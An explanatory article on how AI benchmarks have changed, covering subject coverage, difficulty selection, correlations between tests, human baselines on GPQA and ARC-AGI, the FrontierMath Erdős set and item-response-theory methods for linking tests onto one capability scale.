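MMLU (2020) consists of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from practice exams and other public sources. MMLU-Pro (2024) sorts its questions into 14 subjects. It leaves out the MMLU questions that more than four of eight small language models got right, and adds new ones, mainly in science, mathematics and engineering. It also raises the number of options to as many as ten, which makes a guess less likely to be right.

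Humanity's Last Exam (2025) dropped the old questions altogether in favour of specialists' submissions that leading models had failed and reviewers had approved.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 14,042 | 12,032 | 2,500 |
| Mathematics | 8% | 11% | about 42% |
| Humanities, social sciences and law | 55% | 30% | under 10% |
| Answer format | Four options | Up to ten options | 24% multiple-choice, the rest short exact answers |
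| Questions with images | None | None | About 14% |

The shares use each benchmark's own subject labels, which don't match exactly, but the shift is too large for labelling to explain. The submission rules probably explain much of the shift, because they called for one short, indisputable answer, and such questions are easier to write in mathematics than in history or law. The subject mix did become narrower across this series of benchmarks, while the questions and answers became more varied in form.

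### Whether fewer subjects mean less information

Losing subjects matters less for ranking models if the subjects all rank them the same way. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) measures this with *effective dimensionality*. It splits the differences between models into independent components and calculates the share λᵢ of the variation that each component accounts for. The effective dimensionality is 1/Σλᵢ². It is 1 if a single component accounts for all the variation, and about 1.5 if three components account for 80%, 10% and 10%.

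MMLU-Pro's 14 subject scores have an effective dimensionality of only 1.1. A model's rank in one subject nearly determines its rank in the others, so dropping a few subjects would hardly change the leaderboard. A long list of categories can therefore make a test look broader than it is. A test of whether models can call software functions has 20 categories but a dimensionality of 1.5, while BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks all under one label, reaches 29. That figure is inflated, because only eight or nine of its components can be distinguished from chance.

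Effective dimensionality only captures how models differ from one another. If every model were equally bad at law, law questions would add nothing to it, but a law firm would still want to know about the weakness. The measure also depends on which models the researchers include, so a future model trained mainly on mathematics could change the result. MMLU-Pro's low figure is a reason not to worry much about rankings, but it doesn't justify treating a mathematics-heavy exam as a test of every subject.

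A harder test can also cover a narrower range of difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, place each item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and prove that a benchmark can completely miss an improvement that falls in a gap between its items. Running the test more often doesn't help. Likewise, a successor that drops easy items can completely miss a decline in performance on them.

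Sun and colleagues also give a limit on how far a benchmark's mix of difficulties can distort a comparison between two models. The benchmark's estimate of the gap between them can be wrong by at most L × W. L is the fastest rate at which the gap changes along the difficulty scale, and W is the average distance the benchmark's items would have to move along that scale to match the mix of difficulties that people care about. If L is 0.5 and W is 0.1, the error is at most 5 points, so a model that leads by 6 points on the intended mix can't trail on the benchmark. Of the 25 benchmarks they examined, 10 had a W of at least 0.1 relative to an even spread of difficulties. An even spread is only a neutral default, and a benchmark for novices or for experts should depart from it.

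### Benchmarks that widened coverage

Some newer tests cover activities that no exam in the MMLU line includes. OSWorld and its successor, OSWorld 2.0, test whether a model can operate a computer through its graphical interface, and GDPval tests professional tasks. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combines results from 30 benchmarks for *agents*, systems in which a model acts over many steps with tools. The benchmarks range from programming and scientific research to legal and clinical work. Models had nearly saturated the function-calling tests and were improving fastest at programming, while office workflows were hardest for them.

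It is therefore fair to call the successor exams narrower, but benchmarks as a whole have become broader. Someone who follows only the best-known hard exam will miss this because the broadening happened in other tests.

### Why hard tests favour answers that a computer can check

Benchmark makers have to grade every answer from each new model. Of the 30 benchmarks in Krsteski and colleagues' collection, 29 use a script, an exact match with an answer key, or a language model as judge, and only one relies on human graders. The collection probably exaggerates the imbalance, since it required results for individual tasks, which are easier to obtain when grading is automatic. But cost is clearly one reason for automatic grading. eWeek reported that Epoch AI presented FrontierMath as a good measure of complex scientific reasoning partly because mathematical problems can be "rigorously and automatically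 verified", while other fields may need subjective judgment or expensive tests.

Experts are easier to recruit for writing closed questions than for designing open-ended tests. A specialist who knows a surprising result can turn it into a question with a single number as the answer, whereas a test of teaching or negotiation needs a realistic situation, other participants and an agreed standard of success.

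However, automatic grading no longer requires closed answers. HarveyAI-Lab, one of the benchmarks in the collection, has 1,000 legal tasks and uses a language model as a judge to make about 60 separate checks on each. This allows open-ended work to be graded automatically, if the judge is accurate. But a model completes a task only if it passes every check, which can make the benchmark look very hard even when models do most of the work correctly. A model that had a 98% chance of passing each of 60 checks, independently of the others, would complete only about 30% of the tasks.

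In the First Proof project, experts grade AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not published. First Proof (2026) reports that for the third round, thirty experts met for two days in October to grade five systems on ten problems. The best system solved nine. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, but reviewers judged only four of its ten solutions to have adequate citations, a weakness that a proof checker would not detect. Ten problems are few, though, and experts have to repeat the grading for every new system.

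Publicity may be another influence, because a new benchmark attracts more notice if models fail it. There is good evidence that people choose tasks or questions within a benchmark because models fail them, as SuperGLUE's organisers did and as the prize rules of Humanity's Last Exam encouraged. The evidence that whole benchmarks are selected this way is circumstantial. Epoch AI stressed when it introduced FrontierMath that models solved less than 2% of the problems, and news coverage repeated the figure. That doesn't show that researchers abandon benchmarks on which models do well, or that journals and conferences reject them. Measuring such an effect would require a record of benchmarks that were never released.

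Reports of AI solving research problems have the opposite bias. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* relays a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that successes spread widely while failures rarely get published. A database of attempts on such problems showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, with most successes on the easier ones. The public can therefore hear about tests that models fail and research problems that they solve without seeing a representative sample of either.

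### How hard items weaken the correlation between tests

If two tests both measure general ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other. But the correlation between the two sets of scores falls when the models' scores are less spread out, even if the tests still measure the same thing. This is called *range restriction*.

Suppose five models take a pair of broad tests and a pair of hard tests. All four tests have 100 items and measure the same ability, so a model's expected score is the same on both tests in a pair.

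| Model | Expected score on each broad test | Expected score on each hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1% |
| B | 45% | 1% |
| C | 60% | 2% |
| D | 75% | 3% |
| E | 90% | 5% |

Chance affects which items a model gets right, so its two scores will differ a little. If V is the variance of the expected scores and N is the average variance due to chance, the correlation between the two tests is roughly V/(V + N). This gives 0.96 for the broad tests, where V is 450 and N is 19.5, and 0.49 for the hard tests, where V is 2.24 and N is 2.32. Someone who saw only the hard tests might conclude that they measured two fairly different abilities.

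Increasing each hard test to 2,500 items would fix this problem, returning the correlation to 0.96. But longer tests don't help when the correlation is low because models have different strengths. Suppose general ability spreads scores with a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, and strengths specific to each test add a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation is then 400/(400 + 25), or 0.94. On a very hard test, only a few leading models score much above zero, and they are likely to be close in general ability. If general ability spreads their scores by only 5 points, the correlation falls to 25/(25 + 25), or 0.5. Half of the variation in scores then comes from strengths specific to the test, such as those gained from extra training in mathematics, so a lead on that test is weak evidence of a lead in anything else.

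The choice of models can reverse the correlation between two benchmarks. Across 4,576 models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about +0.5 between scores on MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. In a chosen subset of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64. They attribute the reversal to differences in model size, so it isn't a clean example of range restriction. But it shows that anyone who quotes a correlation between two benchmarks should say which models it came from.

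### Whether a general factor persists

Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many test scores. When people take varied cognitive tests, a single *general factor* typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in their scores. Recent studies have found a stronger general factor in AI benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that one factor could describe a whole leaderboard, apart from some links between tests with related content. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

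This correlation between benchmarks is strong partly because the comparison includes both old and new models, and newer models tend to do better on every test. Two studies tried to remove the effect of release date. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) covers 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, including GDPval and three other tests of professional or tool-using work. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 19 models on five academic and coding benchmarks.

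| Study | Share of the first factor or component | After removing the effect of release date |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share | 59.6% |
| Krakauer | 90% of all variation | 77% |

A general factor remains in both cases. Zhu's estimate of the drop is imprecise, with a 95% interval from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of nearly 33. Controlling for release date also removes some real progress, because newer models are more capable. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in an earlier leaderboard was largely a stand-in for model size. According to Zhu's summary of that work, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once size was taken into account. A strong general factor therefore means that scores vary together, which may reflect size, shared training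 data or general progress rather than a single ability in the models.

Krakauer suggests that the general factor has begun to split. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024. The later group has only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. With four models and four tests, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance even if the scores were random and unrelated. The 64% figure is therefore no evidence that the general factor weakened, and it isn't good evidence that it survived among those models either.

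Zhu found that the four benchmarks of professional work did not form a factor of their own. A simple average of a model's other scores predicted 77% of the variation in its results on them. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, so knowing a model's particular strengths helped a little. This advantage appeared with linear prediction methods but reversed with decision-tree methods, which predicted less well overall. Broadening the subject matter can evidently leave the ranking of models largely unchanged.

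The general factor also has limits. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found mostly weak or negative correlations between tests of capability and tests of safety. None of these studies settles what happens among a few rival models released at about the same time, where range restriction is most severe, although people most often use hard benchmarks to compare such models.

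### From FrontierMath's tiers to open problems

FrontierMath has gone furthest in replacing its questions with harder ones. In its original tiers, mathematicians wrote problems whose answers they knew, and models had to produce those answers. The best score on Tier 4 was 31% in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. By June, the best score on the corrected version was 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

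Epoch AI then turned to problems that nobody had solved. For its Open Problems collection, mathematicians proposed questions that had resisted serious attempts, and an editorial board chose among them. Epoch AI admits a problem only if a computer can verify the solution, according to *About FrontierMath*. This excludes most research mathematics, where the aim is usually to prove a general statement, because a program can check a particular graph or formula but not an ordinary written proof. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind.

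FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, avoids the first restriction. Its problems come from a catalogue of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) requires a proof written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A model can succeed by proving or disproving a conjecture, so a false conjecture is still a valid problem.

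Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue, had earlier criticised the use of Erdős problems as a benchmark because many were obscure and turned out to be easy once someone looked at them. For this benchmark, he selected the problems he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open, and included only those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He ended up with 68 conjectures from 65 problems. Three of the conjectures propose different answers to the same question, so a proof of one would also settle the other two.

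The new format allowed far more kinds of mathematical statement, but the choice of source narrowed the subject matter. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Bloom acknowledges a heavy bias towards topics he and Erdős liked, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns against treating the problems as a sample of all mathematics.

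Lean also adds work that has little to do with finding the idea, so a model could discover a correct argument and still score nothing. For an earlier Erdős problem, an OpenAI model's written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the Lean library lacked.

### First results on the Erdős set

Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures (3%), and the other four, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

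Astra also disproved a third conjecture, by Erdős, about how densely one can pack numbers whose subsets all have different sums. That solution cost $405, but it didn't count towards Astra's score because Epoch AI had calculated the model's spending at another model's lower prices, which gave it a larger budget than intended.

Repeated runs suggest that Astra's two successes weren't luck, as they easily could have been with a single attempt per problem. It solved one of the problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. With larger budgets and other settings, it solved five conjectures at least once, although it solved two of those in only one of three attempts each. A further 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures all failed. The whole effort cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. The other four models, which solved none, had no such extra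 attempts, so their results can't be compared with Astra's five solutions.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had already solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Later models may learn these solutions in training. Epoch AI's remedy is to leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest.

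Removing solved conjectures protects against contamination, but it also selects the items again. If all 17 solved conjectures drop out, Astra's official score on the other 51 is zero, because both of its successes are among the 17. The rule works like adversarial filtering in which the adversary is anyone, human or machine, who solves a conjecture. A later model could be much better than Astra and still score close to zero.

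### Why there is no human baseline

People score zero on the Erdős set at its release because Bloom could choose only problems that nobody had solved. Astra's 3% therefore doesn't show that it is better at mathematics than mathematicians are. The benchmark excludes the 565 problems in the full catalogue of 1,217 that had already been solved, most of them by people. Also, nobody gave mathematicians the same 68 conjectures with a fixed budget and three days for each.

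It is also hard to tell how difficult an open problem is for people. Some problems stay open because generations of specialists have failed to solve them, while others have had little attention. Bloom tried to choose the first kind, but he and Adamczewski warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method. A solution does establish that a model has produced a result nobody had before, which a score on already solved problems cannot do. Mathematicians then have to read the proof to work out how much new insight it contains.

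It is also becoming harder to say whether a person or a machine solved a problem. In its Open Problems collection, Epoch AI used to credit AI only if the system had worked entirely on its own, and marked every other solution as human. It changed that policy in September 2026, after people solved several problems by directing AI systems.

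## Human baselines on selected items

Many benchmark makers keep an item only if enough people answered it correctly, whereas the Erdős set excludes problems that people have solved. Keeping the items that people answer correctly raises the *human baseline*, the human score that readers compare with a model's score, just as keeping the items that models fail lowers the models' scores. If makers do both, people will be far ahead of models at release, and part of that lead will come from the selection.

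### Whose score the baseline is

A human baseline can describe the average person, the average expert, the best individual or a pooled group, which is counted as solving an item if enough of its members do. These figures can differ widely even when they come from the same answers. Suppose nine people take a test of 100 items, and each person independently has a 60% chance of solving each item.

| Baseline | Expected score |
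|---|---|
| Average person | 60% |
| Best of the nine | about 67% |
| Group, if a majority must be right | 73% |
| Group, if two members must be right | 99.6% |
| Group, if one member must be right | 99.97% |

A model that scored 70% on this test would on average beat every individual, but it would lose to all three versions of the group. All nine individuals are equally good here, so the highest scorer's lead over the average is due entirely to chance.

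### "Superhuman" scores on SuperGLUE and SQuAD

SuperGLUE's organisers chose tasks partly by how far people outperformed machines on them, so a task almost had to show a human lead to be included. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reports that systems based on BERT trailed people by nearly 20 points. By 2023, the human baseline had dropped to eighth place on the leaderboard. On SQuAD2.0, a set of reading questions about Wikipedia passages, the human baseline had dropped to thirtieth, and researchers were calling the leading systems superhuman.

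Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues (2023) found in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that on almost all the SuperGLUE tasks, people had answered only a sample of the questions that the models answered. For BoolQ, a task with yes-or-no questions about a passage, the sample was 100 questions, or 3% of the test set. People scored 89.0% on it, and one of the leading systems scored 92.4% on the full set. With 100 questions, the human score has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the choice of sample alone could explain the system's lead.

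The methods also varied from task to task. Some baselines used a majority vote of five workers, which tends to raise the score, while another averaged individual workers' results. The first version of SQuAD scored one worker's answer against the other workers' answers, which probably understated human performance. Workers on one SuperGLUE task earned $3.60 an hour and had little reason to be careful. Some answer keys were also wrong. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly good substitute for shampoo, but according to the key it is bad to wash your hair with it. A model can learn a dataset's quirks from its training examples and match such a key, while a person who answers correctly from the passage is marked wrong.

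Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that the claims of superhuman performance had no sound basis, and that nobody could claim the opposite without a fair test either. They asked benchmark makers to train and pay human participants properly, describe who they were, and publish their individual answers so that others could recalculate the baseline.

More recent guidance puts such advice into checklists. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to pilot a test and calibrate its baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them. Developers should also describe the resources participants could use and any differences between the human test and the model's. Developers without a human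 baseline should explain why and offer another reference point.

### GPQA Diamond

GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, which keeps only the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts missed.

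This rule widens the gap between the two human scores. Suppose three non-experts tried every question, and each had a 34% chance of answering any question correctly. On the questions that most of them missed, their recorded score would be about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. New non-experts would score 34% on those questions, because all the questions are equally hard and the rule selected those on which the first group was unlucky.

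The selection rule favours questions that the expert checkers answered correctly, sometimes by luck, so it inflates their scores. Applied strictly, it would give the original checkers 100% on Diamond. LabIndex, a catalogue of benchmarks, lists their accuracy as 81.3%, so the makers must have included some questions that an expert missed, perhaps where the expert later recognised a clear mistake. New experts should still do worse than the ones who helped select the questions. The retest formula used earlier for models gives a rough estimate of the gap. If experts' chances of success follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, two correct answers change it to Beta(a + 2, b), with a mean of (a + 2)/(a + b + 2). With an average of 65% on the full set, new experts would score 88% on the selected questions if a + b = 1, where experts mostly succeed or fail on the same questions, but 71% if a + b = 10, where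 success depends heavily on which expert answers.

OpenAI did something close to this retest when it released o1, recruiting experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). The experts scored just under 70%, according to a press report that Human Progress quotes, and o1 scored 77.3%. OpenAI called o1 the first model to surpass human experts on the benchmark, but cautioned that this didn't make it more capable than someone with a PhD in all respects.

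The experts' score is close to the lower of the two estimates, so regression to the mean may explain much of the drop from 81.3%. OpenAI's recruits may also have been less specialised than the original checkers or tried less hard. The announcement doesn't say how many experts OpenAI recruited, how it matched them to questions, or how long they had, details that would help explain the drop.

| Expert score | What it describes | Did o1 beat it with 77.3%? |
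|---|---|---|
| 65% | Original experts, all 448 questions | Yes |
| 74% | The same experts, discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards | Yes |
| Just under 70% | OpenAI's recruits on Diamond | Yes |
| 81.3% | Original experts on Diamond | No |

People often attach figures to the wrong set. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, for example, gives the full set's 65% and 34% when describing Diamond. An overall expert score also averages results from different people, since the original experts answered questions in their own fields. o1 got 92.8% of the physics questions right but only 64.7% of the chemistry questions, so its overall lead doesn't show that it outperformed chemists.

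The top model now outscores humans whichever human baseline is used. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a top score of 95.45% (189 of 198 questions) as of September 2026, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because it is saturated.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The makers of the ARC-AGI series look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people tried the private tasks of the first version and scored 97% and 98%. Both were capable individuals, and nobody measured an official average for the general public on those tasks.

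For the second version, released in March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation selected tasks using both machine and human results. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the foundation removed every evaluation task that a program had solved in a 2020 contest, where brute-force search was the dominant method. It then tested candidate tasks on more than 400 members of the public and kept those that at least two people solved within two tries. In its launch announcement, ARC Prize (2025) described the new version as harder for AI "while maintaining the same relative ease for humans".

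People solved 100% of the tasks by this standard, while Epoch AI gives an average human score of 60%. Both figures can be true because about nine or ten people attempted each task, according to ARC Prize. If nine people each had a 60% chance of solving a task, five or six of them would solve it on average.

1. The chance that nobody solves the task is 0.4⁹, or 0.03%.
2. The chance that exactly one person solves it is 9 × 0.6 × 0.4⁸, or 0.35%.
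3. The chance that at least two people solve it is what remains, 99.6%.

Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the two-person rule admits many that most people fail. If each person has only a 20% chance of solving a task, it still qualifies 56% of the time. The 100% figure is a condition for entering the benchmark, so it doesn't measure how a typical person would score. The new tasks are clearly harder for people than those in the first version, although comparing 100% with the first version's 98% makes them look slightly easier. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives average solving times of about 30 seconds for the first version and 300 seconds for the second.

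The average is uncertain too. Chollet and colleagues report a success rate of 62% over all attempts, including those on tasks they later rejected, and 66% for the finished benchmark, or 75% if each task counts equally. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, so it made sense to skip hard ones. Any view longer than five seconds still counted as an attempt, so people who tried hard at every task might well have done better.

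### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring rule

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and goal by trial and error. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and the rest are private. The ARC Prize Foundation planned for ten members of the public to try each game, and kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter.

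ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 out of 14 finished the hardest. The listed results total 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. The private games are harder. If ten people try a game that only one person in ten can finish, there is a 26% chance that at least two of them will finish it, which is enough to pass the two-person rule.

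The score also depends on how many actions a player takes:

1. For each level, the baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.
2. A model that completes the level in a actions scores (h/a)², and can earn slightly more than 100% if it is faster than the baseline.
3. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the last level has five times the weight of the first. The game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.
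4. The final score is the average over all games.

A model that finished every level with twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%. One that matched the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%.

ARC-AGI-3 bases each level's human baseline only on people who completed that level. On the last level of the hardest public game, that was two of the fourteen people. A score of 100% therefore means matching a typical successful player on every level, which is a much higher standard than matching an average person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

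A forum user, momom2, objected that the scoring guarantees high human scores and penalizes anything below them. The point about penalties is fair, because squaring the ratio turns a modest inefficiency into a large loss. But if the average tester scores about 48%, the rule penalizes most people too. The more serious problem is that readers who see "humans 100%" beside a model's score will assume it is the human average.

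### From 0.5% to 99.9%

| Version | Date | Score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | 20% | Contest winner |
| | Early 2024 | 34% | Best system |
| | Late 2024 | 88% | Preview of OpenAI's o3 |
| | July 2026 | 97.5% | Claude Opus 5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% | o3 |
| | 2025 contest | 24% | NVARC |
| | 2026 | about 85% | Gemini Deep Think |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
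| | July 2026 | 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 |
| | September 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra |

The rows aren't all comparable. Contest entries ran under computing limits, as *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes, while the o3 preview used an estimated $20,000 of computing per task to reach 88%. The contest entries also ran on different private tasks from the commercial models.

GPT-6 Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it through two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model can remember. At launch, ARC Prize had required one bare interface for every model because, it argued, scores from a harness built for these games measure the ingenuity of the harness's designers. In ARC Prize's own trials, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

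OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the bare interface severely limited its models' performance. The interface discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, as it does in its own products, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores under both conditions. With the Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, Astra's best score was 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its reasoning and summarises long conversations, its best was 99.9%, at a lower cost. Each is the highest of six runs at different reasoning settings. The setting made little difference with the Provider Adapter, where the lowest score was 96.7%,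 but the lowest Standard score was 17.5%.

The Provider Adapter is the fairer choice for comparing Astra with people, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model works under the same conditions. Mixing the two is a mistake, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the gain is from 7.8% to 62.7%. Strands Agents, which develops a harness and so has an interest in the result, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.2%. The claim is unverified, but if it holds up, older models were also much better at these games than their official scores suggested.

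OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, and TNW reports that the company declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had begun, based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize agreed that Astra had passed human parity in action efficiency. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Semafor reported that Chollet said at launch that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize's position is consistent with that, since a system can make real progress towards AGI without reaching it.

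Astra probably beat the average tester on either harness. It scored 62.7% on the Standard harness in the private games, which are harder than the public games on which the average tester would have scored an estimated 48%. Only the comparison with a typical successful player depends on which harness ARC Prize used.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has no measured human baseline for the whole exam, and an individual's score would be hard to interpret because nobody knows all of its subjects. A specialist who could attempt 2% of the 2,500 questions and got 80% of those right would answer 40 correctly. Guessing on the remaining multiple-choice questions, with five options each, would add about 118 more. The total would be roughly 6%, between the scores of GPT-4o and o1 when the exam came out.

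A pool of all the contributors would score close to 100%, because each question's author would give the listed answer, even where it is wrong. The record of 54.8% is far above what any individual would likely score and far below the pool's score, but neither comparison shows whether a model can match a chemist at chemistry.

Scores from specialists in each subject would be more useful. The closest thing to them is the makers' own review in biology, chemistry and health, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers. Checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, so specialists given only the questions would probably give the official answer to fewer than 82% of them.

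## Keeping one scale while the tests change

GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, scored 78% on a mock mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI. A chart that switched from the contest to FrontierMath once models had mastered the contest could show a 59-point drop with no change in the model. Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, so anyone who wants a longer record has to put old and new tests on a common scale.

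### Linking two tests

Examiners developed *item response theory* to compare students who had sat different exams. It is a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model with ability θ passes an item is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty *b* is the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The slope *a* sets how quickly the chance rises around that point. The same curve can describe the score on a whole test, and its slope is steep when the items are similar in difficulty.

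Suppose models A, B and C take both an old test and a new one, while model D takes only the new one.

| Model | Old test | New test | Ability θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.0% | 2.3% | 0 |
| B | 73.1% | 9.5% | 1 |
| C | 88.1% | 32.1% | 2 |
| D | not taken | 90.0% | about 4 |

1. Ability has no natural zero or unit, so fix the scale by giving the old test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.
2. Convert each old score s to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)). These are 0, 1 and 2, which are the abilities of A, B and C.
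3. Convert their new scores in the same way, which gives −3.75, −2.25 and −0.75. The log-odds rise by 1.5 for each unit of ability, so the new test's slope is 1.5. They would reach zero at an ability of 2.5, which is its difficulty.
4. D's 90% has log-odds of 2.2, so its ability is 2.5 + 2.2/1.5, or about 4. It would be expected to score 98% on the old test.

The third step depends on the models that took both tests. Without them, D's 90% could mean that D is very able or that the new test is easy, and more results from models that took only one test wouldn't show which. Test makers can also link the tests by putting some of the same questions in both. These shared questions are called *anchor items*, and they work only if their difficulty stays the same. If they leak into training data, newer models will do better on them and seem more able than they are, and the new test will seem harder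 than it is.

Overlap also has to occur where scores can vary. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the standard formula for how much an item helps to locate a model's ability, a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's slope and P is the model's chance of passing it. With a slope of 1, the value is 0.25 for an item the model has a 50% chance of passing and 0.0099, about 25 times less, for one it has a 99% chance of passing. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total across items, so it is 0.2 units for a hundred items of the first kind and 1.0 for a hundred of the second.

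Items that all models pass or all models fail are nearly useless for linking tests, because the results don't show how far the items' difficulty is from the models' ability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this approach to published results. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with three or fewer scores. They used each model's average score on a benchmark because results for individual items are often unavailable. They then fitted a capability for every model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark, so that the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, the commonsense test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

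The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates as results come in, uses the same method. The current version sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and estimates a range of plausible values for every other model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the role of the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify for the index, which excludes models whose results are nearly all at the floor or the ceiling.

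According to *Included benchmarks*, Epoch AI first rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero and the noise ceiling, where it has an estimate, counts as 100%. In the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, 43% of the problems were faulty, so the ceiling would be 57% and a raw score of 40% would become about 70%. Models do pass some faulty problems, so this adjustment can overstate their scores.

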